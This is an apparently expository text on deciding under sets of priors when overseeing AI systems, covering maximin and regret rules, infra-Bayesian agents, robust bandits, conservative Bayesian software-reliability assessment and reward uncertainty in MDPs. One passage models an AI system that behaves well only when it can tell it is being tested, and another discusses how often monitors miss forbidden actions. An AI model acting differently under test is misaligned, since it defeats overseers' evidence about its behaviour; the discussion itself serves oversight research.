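Acting still beats withholding under every prior, so the earlier certificate remains correct. But now that asking is also an option, acting is no longer certified as the best choice. Asking is better when the prior on H1 is below about 0.907, and acting is better above that, so neither is certified against the other.

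Maximin and minimax regret both select asking. The three elimination rules discard withholding and permit the other two actions. The regret column also shows that asking is within 0.03 of the best listed action whichever prior is correct. This claim is weaker than a certificate but still useful, because few overseers would care about a shortfall that small.

The value of asking is an assumption. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) treats deferring to a human as an ordinary action, scored either by a fixed penalty for abstaining or by the utility of the human's final decision. Under the second method, which is more informative here, the −2 could represent a reviewer who wrongly approves one mismatched system in fifty, with a loss of 100 each time. Asking would be less attractive if the reviewer were easier to fool.

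### Planning before the evidence and choosing after it

When an agent applies maximin to a set of priors, it can matter whether it plans a response to each possible observation in advance or waits for the observation and then chooses, though this makes no difference with a single prior. Grünwald and Halpern (2014) give an example in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*. An agent has to predict whether Y is 0 or 1 and loses 1 for a wrong answer. It knows that Y is 1 with probability 2/3. It will observe X first, but knows nothing about how X and Y are related.

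Before observing X, the best worst-case plan is to predict Y = 1 whatever X turns out to be, with an expected loss of 1/3. After observing X, the agent updates every distribution in the set and finds that the probability of Y = 1 could now be anything from 0 to 1. This widening of the range after an observation is called dilation. The best worst-case choice is then to toss a fair coin, with an expected loss of 1/2. Because this happens for every value of X, the agent knows in advance that it will abandon its plan.

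An overseer could run into the same problem. Suppose the prior on H1 is known to be exactly 0.95, and the system will describe its values in one of two ways, but nobody knows how either description relates to the objective. A plan to let the system act whichever description it gives has an expected utility of 4.5 under every distribution in the set. After the overseer hears either description, the worst-case posterior of H1 is 0 and the worst-case expected utility of letting the system act is −100, so maximin requires withholding permission. An overseer who applies maximin after hearing the description would therefore be better off not asking for it.

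Grünwald and Halpern explain the clash by imagining a bookie who picks the distribution to maximize the agent's loss. If the bookie must pick before X is observed, the agent should keep to the plan. If the bookie can wait until X is known, the agent should update and then choose. They see no real inconsistency, because these are different games and each has its own correct strategy. On their account, the overseer should keep to the plan if the relation between objectives and descriptions was fixed before the conversation began, as it would be for a system that has finished training.

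The two strategies can agree if the set is rectangular, meaning that it contains every combination of an allowed distribution for X with allowed distributions for Y given X. Grünwald and Halpern prove that a rectangular set always has a plan that is best both before and after the observation. An analyst can make any set rectangular by adding the missing combinations, but in the prediction example this produces the set of all distributions and loses the one known fact, that Y is 1 with probability 2/3.

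For statistical problems, Giacomini and colleagues describe a trade-off between making a plan before seeing the data and choosing afterwards. Under some regularity conditions, the best plan made in advance is also Bayes-optimal for a least favourable prior, which guarantees that no other plan is at least as good everywhere and better somewhere. That plan is hard to compute outside simple models. Choosing after seeing the data is much easier but lacks that guarantee.

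Certificates avoid this clash because they compare actions one prior at a time. Suppose that, after every possible observation, the planned action is at least as good as the alternatives under every prior. Under each prior, a plan's value in advance is the average of its values after the observations, so the plan was also at least as good in advance as any other. Dilation makes agreement among the priors rarer and can prevent certification, but no observation will reverse a plan that has been certified.

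### Is maximin too cautious?

Maximin ignores every prior except the worst one for each action, which can look paranoid. One defence is that people often prefer known odds to unknown ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Daniel Ellsberg's example of an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "not red" than on "not blue". No single probability distribution supports both choices, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the opposite. Maximin supports both, because the worst-case chance of winning is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "not red" and 1/3 for "not blue". The pattern isn't universal, though, and shows at most that such caution is common.

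Grünwald and Halpern reply more directly that the maximin choice often coincides with an ordinary Bayesian choice under a spread-out prior that nobody would call pessimistic. How cautious maximin is depends mainly on the set of priors. With ε = 0.1 and the informative statement, it selects acting over withholding. If the set contains every prior, one of them gives H1 zero probability, so acting is worth −100 in the worst case however good the evidence is. If the overseer therefore withholds and the base prior was right, the overseer gives up an expected 8.8. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) describes the same limit for its own rule, which depends only on the worst outcome once the set includes all distributions.

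Another objection is that sets of priors lead to sure losses over a series of decisions. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, gives a version in which the agent refuses a sure gain. The agent's probability of rain ranges from 10% to 80%. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B, offered immediately afterwards, wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Accepting both gains $5 whatever the weather. But an agent who applies maximin to each bet separately refuses both, because the worst-case expected value is −$5 for Bet A and −$7.50 for Bet B. E-admissibility permits the same refusals, because a high probability of rain justifies refusing A and a low one justifies refusing B. Elga concludes that perfectly rational agents have precise probabilities.

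Elga considers whether the agent could avoid the problem by always using the midpoint of the range, here 45%. A ticket that pays $100 if it rains would then be worth exactly $45, which brings back the false precision that sets of priors were supposed to remove.

The philosophical replies mostly concern how the agent should treat a sequence of decisions. Levi, who helped originate credal sets, accepted that a rational agent might refuse both bets, since nothing obliged it to use the same distribution for both decisions. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, finds an acceptable rule that gives the intuitive answer to Elga's puzzle, but also constructs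 a more elaborate puzzle that is harder to avoid.

In the original puzzle, a maximin agent that looks ahead and counts its total winnings accepts both bets. If it already holds A, it will accept B, because B turns a possible loss into a certain $5. Knowing this, it accepts A as well. Elga's case therefore seems to me a good argument against judging each step in isolation, but a weaker one against sets of priors. When an overseer approves a long task one step at a time, the listed alternatives should include whole sequences of steps, because a series of individually defensible refusals or approvals can be worse than another sequence under every prior.

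### When the guarantee holds

All of these rules take the set as given. Simeone proves a result for the case where an analyst constructs the set from data. The maximin action is the one with the highest worst-case expected utility over the set, and the guaranteed value is that utility.

If the set contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ the maximin action's true expected utility is at least the guaranteed value.

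If the set contains the true distribution, the action's expected utility under that distribution is at least the guaranteed value, because the guaranteed value is the minimum expected utility over the whole set. The guarantee can therefore fail only when the set excludes the true distribution, which happens with probability at most δ.

By the same argument, a certificate is trustworthy if the set of priors contains the correct one and the likelihoods and utilities are right. An analyst who plugs in the observed frequencies instead of using such a set will overestimate a given action's value about half the time in large samples.

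Simeone also gives a recipe for a set with known coverage. Take every distribution whose total variation distance from the observed frequencies is at most

r = √[(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2n]

where k is the number of possible states and n the number of past cases. With two states, this distance is just the difference in the probability of H1. For 95% coverage, 100 past cases give r = 0.148. If 99% of comparable systems had turned out to have matching objectives, the overseer would need about 335 of them before the lowest probability in the set reached the 10/11 that acting requires. A larger set covers the truth more reliably but guarantees less.

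For AI objectives, nobody has 335 comparable systems whose objectives are known. A set based on expert judgement may well contain the truth, but there is no way to calculate its δ.

Choosing an action can also break coverage. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) considers a separate set of predicted outcomes for each action, and shows that even if each set has reliable coverage, the set for the chosen action may not. If ten actions each have a 95% set and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one set is wrong is about 40%. A decision-maker looking for the highest guaranteed value is then more likely to choose an action whose set wrongly excludes bad outcomes. Simeone's result avoids this problem because it uses the same set for every action.

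A worst-case analysis can also allow for the set itself being wrong. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) does this by giving a small weight to losses outside the covering set. For the overseer, suppose there is a 5% chance that the set of priors misses the truth, and that a miss means the full loss under H2. Acting's worst-case value then falls from 7.48 to 2.1, while asking a human falls only from 8.75 to 8.2. Once the chance of a miss exceeds about 7%, acting is worse than withholding. A safeguard with little downside can therefore be worth having mainly because it limits the damage when the set is wrong.

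### Infra-Bayesian agents

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of agents that learn and that choose by maximin over sets of hypotheses. It grew out of a concern in AI alignment research that an agent's hypotheses could never include an exact description of a world containing the agent. It changes the update rule so that an agent's later choices stay consistent with its original plan. When an observation rules out some possible futures, ordinary updating discards them. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps the value they would have contributed as a constant added to each hypothesis's score.

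In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working infra-Bayesian agent for simple problems in which the state doesn't change. They checked that the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian one when its set had only one element. They then tested it on bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several "arms" and receives a random reward.

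In one test, arm 1 paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism could reset both probabilities at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose arm 2, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. Its regret could reach 0.3 per step, compared with 0.5 for an agent that always chose arm 1. The result is modest because the Bayesian agents in the comparison had extreme priors, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2.

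They also tried Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in an opaque box only if it expects the agent to leave behind a second box containing $1. The agent took only the opaque box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeded 55%, which is the optimal policy. It was given the payoffs and the accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

In the more revealing "trap bandit", one arm gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, but not a safe one, the 70% arm also has a small chance of a reward of −1000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which arm was which but none to whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents also assigned a probability to the world being risky, either the true one or a badly wrong one. The table gives the results for the Bayesian agents that always picked the arm with the highest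 expected reward.

| Worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, prior of 99% risky | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% risky | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |

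Thompson sampling, which explores by acting on hypotheses drawn at random from the posterior, barely helped the misinformed agent, whose catastrophe rate was still 0.645. The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian that knew the true risk. But in mostly safe worlds its median regret was 39.6, about a hundred times the Bayesian's. The agent was avoiding a trap that almost never existed, and its regret was equivalent to 99 pulls of the worse arm, at 0.4 per pull.

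The regrets are consistent with a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull. At that rate, a Bayesian agent that has learned which arm gives more reward will still avoid that arm if it thinks the probability of a risky world is above 4%. Only a Bayesian very confident of safety, like the one with the 1% prior, would make the mistake of pulling it. Someone who can't decide whether the probability is 10% or 90% doesn't need maximin here, because both are above 4%.

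Aryal and colleagues motivate the work with agents whose hypotheses leave out the real world, but in every experiment the infra-Bayesian agent's hypotheses included the real environment. The results therefore show that the agent is protected against wrong weights on known hypotheses, but the experiments don't test what happens when the right hypothesis is missing. The implementation is also limited to small sets of hypotheses and finite outcomes, and its regret still grows in proportion to time.

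### Robust bandits

Whether such agents could work at scale depends partly on computation. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) introduced a setting, since renamed robust bandits, in which each arm has a set of outcome distributions that the learner doesn't know at first. In each round, the learner picks an arm and an adversary picks any distribution from that arm's set. Regret compares the learner's total reward with what it could have guaranteed if it had known the sets from the start. The learner only has to discover the limits on the adversary's choices, not predict the choices themselves.

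Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give a polynomial-time algorithm for one class of robust bandit problems. The arms and the outcomes each fill a ball in Euclidean space, rewards are linear, and each hypothesis limits the average outcome by linear equations, with a technical condition that keeps the solutions from merely grazing the ball. The algorithm's regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. No algorithm can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors.

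The learner keeps an ellipsoid of the average outcomes it has learned are possible. It scores each arm by its worst case, with a penalty that makes outcomes far outside the ellipsoid count for less, and plays the arm with the highest score. The scores are optimistic because the ellipsoid starts small and leaves out possibilities the learner has not yet seen. If the observed average falls too far outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges it and chooses again. The learner does this only about log T times in T rounds, which keeps the regret from learning low. An earlier version played each arm for a fixed number of rounds and had regret of about T^(2/3). The AI model GPT-6 Astra found the improvement to √T.

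Small changes to the setting make the problem NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP. Two such changes are replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite list, and letting the arms fill a general polytope. With either change, finding the best worst-case arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also construct an example in which that step is easy but learning is still hard.

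A simplex is a natural way to describe uncertainty over a finite list of outcomes, so the hard cases can arise in ordinary problems. The √T guarantee also applies to a total over many rounds, and its constant grows with the range of possible rewards. It would allow a learner to make some serious early mistakes, which is acceptable for a recommendation system but not for an overseer deciding once whether to risk a loss of 100.

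## Worst-case priors in the assessment of safety-critical software

Before a nuclear plant can rely on software to shut down its reactor, an assessor has to judge how likely the software is to fail when it has to act. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, bases that judgement on the worst prior in a set. It is the closest existing practice to the certificate described earlier. The assessor states only the few probabilities the evidence supports, such as a 75% chance that the software fails on at most one demand in 100,000, and the set contains every prior that agrees with those statements.

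Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, describe the decision as a maximin choice between accepting and rejecting the software. Accepting is worth the unknown probability that the software will handle its next m demands correctly, and rejecting is worth the minimum acceptable value of that probability. Rejecting has the same value under every prior, so if accepting is at least as good in the worst case, it is at least as good under every prior in the set. Accepting on this basis is therefore certified against rejecting, the only other listed action.

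### One point in each interval

The unknown quantity is x, the probability that the software fails on a single demand. The assessor divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and gives each interval a probability, without saying how that probability is spread inside it. Suppose the software then handles k demands without a failure. For a prior π, the posterior probability that it will also handle the next m is

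Σ (1 − x)^(k+m) π(x) ÷ Σ (1 − x)^k π(x)

Linearisation shows where the worst prior puts its weight. If q is the current guess at the answer, each unit of weight at x contributes

(1 − x)^k × [(1 − x)^m − q]

to the sum that we have to minimise. The total weight in each interval is fixed, so the sum is smallest when all of an interval's weight sits at the point where this expression is lowest. A search over infinitely many priors becomes a search for one number per interval.

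As x increases, the expression falls and then rises. Software with x near 0 would almost certainly survive the next m demands. Software with x near 1 would almost certainly have failed already, so that hypothesis has hardly any posterior weight after k successes. The most damaging failure probability, y*, lies in between, high enough to threaten the claim but low enough for the software to have passed the tests by luck. The worst-case prior therefore puts each interval's weight at the point closest to y*, which is y* itself for the interval that contains it.

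The location of y* depends on the answer, because

(1 − y*)^m = q × k ÷ (m + k)

and the answer depends in turn on where the weight goes. Salako and Muhammad prove that only one pair of values satisfies both conditions. An analyst can find this fixed point with Dinkelbach's method, which converged quickly in every case they checked, though they leave a general proof to future work.

Pericchi's objection that nobody would hold such a concentrated prior applies here too. Salako and Muhammad answer that the assessor's beliefs are the interval probabilities, and that the worst-case prior is only the prior consistent with those beliefs that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion from the evidence.

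### 4,602 tests or 46,861

Salako and Muhammad compared the worst case with an ordinary analysis that starts from a uniform prior, under which every failure probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The claim being assessed is that the software has a 99.01% chance of handling its next 46 demands. Under the uniform prior, that chance after k failure-free demands is (k + 1) ÷ (k + 47), so 4,602 failure-free demands are enough to support the claim.

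The worst-case analysis uses only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three intervals: 0.000001 for failure probabilities up to 0.000001, 0.000099 for those between 0.000001 and 0.0001, and 0.9999 for those above 0.0001. The number of failure-free demands rises to 46,861.

The formulas show where the extra 42,000 or so come from. At the end of testing, y* is about 0.00024, or one failure in 4,200 demands, and the worst-case prior puts all of its 0.9999 weight there. The uniform prior spreads the same weight up to certain failure. A few thousand successes rule out most of that range, but they are much weaker evidence against software that fails once in 4,200 demands. After 46,861 successes, that hypothesis still has 89% of the posterior.

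The uniform prior poorly describes anyone's opinion about reactor software, because it puts almost all its probability on failure rates above one in 10,000 demands. The counts are therefore not estimates of how much testing a real system needs, but they do show how much an ordinary analysis can depend on the shape of the prior inside the intervals, for which there is usually no evidence.

### Why one failure can be fatal to the claim

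If the software has failed r times, the likelihood becomes x^r (1 − x)^k. Suppose the assessor specified only two intervals. The worst prior puts the first interval's weight at x = 0. Perfect software cannot have failed, so this weight disappears from the posterior. All the remaining weight sits at one point x₂ in the second interval, so the posterior probability of m more successes is (1 − x₂)^m. The assessor's specification allows x₂ to be arbitrarily close to 1, so the lower bound is zero.

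Further successes don't help, because only one hypothesis is left and its likelihood cancels from the numerator and denominator, however large k is.

A third interval can prevent this. It excludes both perfect software and very unreliable software, so its weight has to stay on software that could plausibly have failed once and succeeded thousands of times. The bound then rises with k but never exceeds (1 − y₂)^m, where y₂ is the upper end of the middle interval. For the 46-demand claim, y₂ has to be below about 0.000216. Otherwise, no amount of testing after a failure will establish the claim.

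Salako and Muhammad argue that the method can be only as conservative as the assessor's limited beliefs allow. A lower bound of zero looks absurd for software that has handled nearly every demand correctly, but they say it shows what those beliefs do not rule out. This seems right to me, and it means the assessor needs evidence for the middle interval before the first failure, because the successes cannot supply it later.

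Developers would normally repair the fault and start counting again from zero. Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that it is more conservative to keep the whole record and assume that the repair changed nothing. The table gives the total number of demands, including failures, that the 46-demand claim requires under that assumption.

| Failures observed | Uniform prior | Worst case, y₂ = 0.0001 | Worst case, y₂ = 0.00002 | Worst case, y₂ = 0.00001 |
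|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 | 39,294 | 40,440 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 | 59,357 | 62,567 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 | 82,957 | 86,230 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 | 252,964 | 256,362 |

The worst-case prior requires roughly five to ten times as many demands as the uniform prior, and the gap remains as the number of failures increases. In the first row, lowering y₂ first reduces the number of demands required and then raises it, because each change alters both the boundaries of the intervals and their probabilities.

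### A different worst prior for each question

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to autonomous vehicles. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose a company aims for a rate a hundred times lower, and an assessor is 90% confident before road testing that the company has achieved it. How many fatality-free miles would then give 95% confidence that the vehicle is at least as safe as a human driver?

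The worst prior puts the 90% exactly at the company's target, the worst rate that counts as success. It puts the other 10% just above the human rate, where a vehicle misses the requirement but has the best chance of driving many miles without a fatality. The prior odds are 9 to 1 and the required odds are 19 to 1, so the likelihood ratio from the test miles has to be 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. With 10% prior confidence, the ratio has to be 171, which takes 476 million miles.

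A RAND Corporation study had used classical statistics, with no prior, and arrived at 275 million miles. Its 95% has a different meaning, which is that a vehicle worse than a human driver would have at most a 5% chance of completing the test without a fatality. Even so, the comparison shows that a worst-case analysis can require less evidence than a conventional one if the assessor has good grounds for confidence at the start.

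The worst prior changes if the assessor wants the vehicle's expected fatality rate instead. The 90% stays at the target, but the 10% moves to whichever rate raises the posterior average most, and that rate falls as fatality-free miles accumulate. After 100 million such miles, it is about 1.05 fatalities per 100 million miles, slightly better than a human driver's rate. This prior gives no probability to rates worse than a human driver's, so an assessor who used it to answer the original question would report 100% confidence that the vehicle is as safe as a human driver, rather than the correct worst-case figure of 96.4%.

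Zhao and colleagues warn that errors of this kind always make the result too optimistic. This is because a prior that is worst for one question is still in the set when we ask another, and no prior in the set can give a less favourable answer than the true worst case. A prior can therefore be pessimistic only with respect to a stated question, and an assessor who wants to make several claims has to repeat the optimisation for each.

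### When successes come in clusters

All of these calculations assume that the tests are independent, so the result of one has no bearing on the next. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows the assessor to doubt this. Its model adds a second unknown, λ, the probability that a test fails if the previous one failed. The tests are independent if λ equals the overall failure probability x, and successes and failures cluster if λ is higher.

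In the extreme case where λ is 1, software that passes the first test passes all of them, so the probability of a flawless record is 1 − x, whatever the number of tests. The secondary protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain had a target of at most one failure in 10,000 demands. If λ were 1, software slightly worse than that target would have almost a 99.99% chance of passing a million tests.

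A simple prior illustrates the effect. It gives 75% probability to software that fails once in 100,000 demands, with independent test results, and 25% to software that fails slightly more often than once in 10,000. In the first case we compare, the less reliable software also has independent test results. In the second, 5 of its 25 percentage points go to software whose test results are perfectly clustered. The table gives the posterior probability that the software meets the one-in-10,000 target.

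| Failure-free tests | All tests independent | 5% on perfect clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 35,000 | 98.6% | 90.4% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 84.7% |
| 500,000 | Over 99.9% | 9.2% |

After half a million successes, the assessor has much less confidence than before any testing. Even good software that fails once in 100,000 demands should have failed about five times by then. The best remaining explanation for the lack of failures is positive correlation, which makes failures cluster. Salako and Zhao prove that worst-case confidence eventually falls to zero whenever the assessor gives any probability to positive correlation and none to perfect software. Doubts about negative correlation, where one failure makes another less likely, have almost no effect.

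Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, suggest that a flawless test record might mislead in practice because the test cases are easier than real demands or because the procedure for checking results misses failures. They also find two circumstances in which confidence does not collapse, one of which is that the software may be perfect. If an assessor assigns a 70% probability to perfection and 5% to positive correlation between test results, worst-case confidence levels off at about 93%. More tests cannot raise it, because perfect software and software whose failures are perfectly clustered explain the record equally well.

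In the other case, the software has a few isolated failures. These are evidence against clustering, and in the autonomous vehicle example they allow confidence to grow towards certainty in the long run, which a record with no failures does not. Consecutive failures require more testing than isolated ones.

### What the records leave out

A worst-case analysis can also be too optimistic because the data lack detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that either allows a vehicle's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly (a false positive) or by missing a danger (a false negative). Some logs record that a failure occurred but not which type.

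If there have been no failures, the missing detail makes no difference. But suppose the monitor fails once after reaching the required 95% confidence. If the assessor treats all failures as one kind, a finite number of further successes can restore confidence. If the assessor knows which kind of failure occurred but has assumed only a minimum for the total failure rate, worst-case confidence drops to zero and stays there.

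The difference arises because the set of priors includes one under which every sufficiently reliable monitor makes only false negatives. Under that prior, a single false positive rules out all of those monitors. Assuming a minimum rate for each kind of failure, here 10⁻¹⁵, excludes that prior and makes recovery possible, though it can still be slow. After a first run of about 900 billion successes, recovery takes around 10 trillion more, roughly a thousand times what the less detailed analysis suggests.

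A worst case over all priors does not allow for information missing from coarse failure records, because the likelihood for an unlabelled failure averages over the possible kinds and hides the most damaging one. Salako and Muhammad address this by running the detailed analysis for every breakdown consistent with the records and keeping the lowest result. They also stress that the guarantee applies only to the evidence and statistical model that the assessor used.

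### From failure rates to objectives

An overseer could try the same approach on an AI system's objective. In the example of the reassuring statement, the overseer would fix the probability of a matching objective at 0.9 and of a mismatched one at 0.1, but leave open how the 0.1 divides among kinds of mismatched system. The argument for one point per interval also applies to classes of objectives, since it never uses the order of the hypotheses. The worst prior puts the whole 0.1 on the kind most likely to produce the statement. If one kind always produces it, the statement provides no evidence of a matching objective in the worst case, and the overseer has no certificate. To get one, the overseer would have to justify a probability below about 0.089 for that kind and show that all other mismatched systems produce the statement at most 10% of the time.

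The mathematics therefore carries over, but two things that make it useful for software do not. Every possible failure rate lies between 0 and 1, so an assessor's intervals cannot leave out the true value. Objectives have no comparable scale, and no list of them is sure to be complete. Assessors can also repeat reliability tests, drawing cases with the same probabilities as in real operation, so each success is evidence about the next real demand. But an objective may matter most in a situation that arises once and that nobody can safely stage.

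An AI system may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. In Salako and Zhao's model, this would look like perfect clustering. The system would pass every test, and a longer record would be no better evidence of how it will behave afterwards. An overseer who starts out 70% confident that the system never fails, and 5% confident that it behaves well only under test, could not get above the same 93%. Greater confidence would require tests that the system cannot distinguish from real use, or another kind of evidence.

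The method transfers more easily to questions about AI failure rates, such as how often a monitor misses a forbidden action in a defined setting. But developers frequently replace their models. Zhao and colleagues studied the equivalent problem for vehicles, where an old version has 69 million fatality-free miles and the assessor is fairly sure that the new version is no worse. If the assessor is certain, the new version needs no further miles. With 99% confidence it needs about 19 million fatality-free miles of its own, and with 80% it needs about 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed. A long run of improving versions doesn't remove the problem, because the latest update may be worse than the version before it.

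The vehicle figures also depend on having 90% confidence before road testing begins. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from safety subsystems that avoid machine learning and are simple enough to verify by conventional methods. For an AI agent, limits on its permissions or network access might serve a similar purpose. They would support a claim about what the agent can do, whatever its objective is.

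Claims like these would belong in a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough. Salako and Muhammad propose using worst-case bounds as numerical sub-claims in these arguments. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes layers of protection, including sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and safeguards against misuse and misalignment after release.

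The applications of conservative Bayesian inference described here are all to conventional protection systems and vehicles, and none is part of a safety case for a frontier AI model. Monitoring would be a reasonable place to start applying the method to such models, because a developer can plant known violations and count how many the monitor misses. The logs should record the kind of violation missed each time, because a count alone would bring back the problem of the unlabelled failure.

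## Describing uncertainty about an AI system's objective

An overseer who wants to put a prior on an AI system's objective must first choose a space of possible objectives. The usual tool for this is a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between states by taking actions. The model fixes the probability of each next state, and a reward function assigns a number to each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the expected total reward from following it. Below, a reward function represents a candidate objective, not the score a developer used in training.

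The most general description treats every entry of the reward function as unknown. With 10 states and 5 actions, there are 50 unknown numbers, and for a language model choosing among texts there are far too many to handle. A shorter description makes the reward a weighted sum of features, such as the number of tasks finished and the number of files deleted, so only the weights are unknown. This excludes any objective that depends on something outside the features. The simplest description is a finite list. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) uses a list of decision processes that share their states and actions but may differ in their rewards, their dynamics and where they start. In the overseer's example, the list has two entries, H1 and H2.

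### Why the mean reward is enough

Suppose an agent looks after a company's file server. Each task it finishes is worth 1. Each old file it deletes is worth r, which is positive if the company needs the space and negative if people still need the files. The agent has three policies.

| Policy | Tasks finished | Files deleted | Value | Best when r is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 7 | 0 | 7 | below −0.75 |
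| Fast | 10 | 4 | 10 + 4r | between −0.75 and 1.5 |
| Clean-up | 4 | 8 | 4 + 8r | above 1.5 |

Each value is the number of times the policy leads to an event multiplied by the reward for that event. The same holds in any Markov decision process. If f(s, a) is the expected number of times a policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted, then

value of the policy = Σ f(s, a) × r(s, a)

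The visits depend on the policy and on how the world works, but not on the reward. When we average over a posterior for r, the visits therefore stay fixed:

expected value of the policy = Σ f(s, a) × (posterior mean of r(s, a))

A risk-neutral agent maximises expected value, so its choice depends only on the mean reward. It will choose the fast policy whether r is certainly 0.5 or has a 30% chance of being −3 and a 70% chance of being 2, because the mean is 0.5 in both cases. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, note that planning this way is simple but ignores the uncertainty about the reward.

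The reduction makes certificates much easier to compute. Each prior in a set, however complicated, contributes a single vector of posterior mean rewards. If the set of priors is convex, so is the set of these vectors, because mixing priors averages their posteriors. To certify one policy against another, an analyst takes the dot product of the difference in their visits and the mean reward vector, and checks that it is never negative for any vector in the set. Minimising this linear quantity is efficient when the set has finitely many flat sides, as *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out for sets of rewards.

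On the file server, suppose r is either −3 or 2, and let p be the posterior probability of −3. The mean of r is 2 − 5p, so the fast policy is best whenever p is between 0.1 and 0.55. If every prior in the set gives a p in that range, the fast policy has a certificate.

Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, give the general form of this range. A policy is optimal exactly when the rewards satisfy a list of linear inequalities, at most one for each state and action. The policy is certified if every posterior mean satisfies them. This certificate covers every alternative policy the model allows, so nobody has to list them, but the model can still omit possible actions.

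The mean is no longer enough if the agent can learn about the reward before it acts. Suppose r is equally likely to be −3 or 2. The mean is −0.5, and the fast policy is worth 8. An agent that could ask for the value of r first would choose the careful policy in one case and the clean-up policy in the other, for an average of 13.5, so the answer is worth up to 5.5. If r were known to be −0.5, the mean would be the same but asking would be worth nothing.

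The reduction also applies only to an agent that is unsure which reward it ought to pursue (question (b) in the introduction). An overseer asking question (a) is trying to predict a system that already has an objective. If that objective is equally likely to have r = −3 or r = 2, the system will either be careful or clean up. An overseer who averaged the two objectives first would predict the fast policy, which the system would not follow under either objective. The overseer instead has to predict the behaviour under each objective, score it by the overseer's own utilities, and then average the scores. The bounds from earlier sections still apply, with those scores as the quantity of interest.

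### Choosing a policy when the reward is imprecise

Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, consider a decision-maker who knows only that the reward function lies in some set. They assume that linear constraints define the set, such as an upper and a lower limit on each reward. They assign no probabilities over the set and use minimax regret, which chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. A policy's regret is how far it falls short of the best policy for the same reward function.

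For the file server, with r anywhere between −3 and 2, a policy's largest regret is always at one end of the range.

| Policy | Value if r = −3 | Value if r = 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Fast | −2 | 18 | 9 |
| Clean-up | −20 | 20 | 27 |
| Fast with probability 65%, otherwise careful | 1.15 | 14.15 | 5.85 |

Maximin selects the careful policy, since its worst value is 7. Among the three pure policies, minimax regret selects the fast one, because the careful policy would forgo 13 if deletions were useful. Randomising achieves the lowest maximum regret, 5.85, which means no policy beats the randomised one by more than that for any r.

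Regan and Boutilier mainly wanted to decide which questions to ask. A person may struggle to give an exact reward but can often say whether it is above some number. Suppose the agent asks whether r is at least −0.5 and hears yes, then asks whether it is at least 0.75 and hears no. The fast policy is now optimal for every remaining value of r, so nobody needs to narrow r any further.

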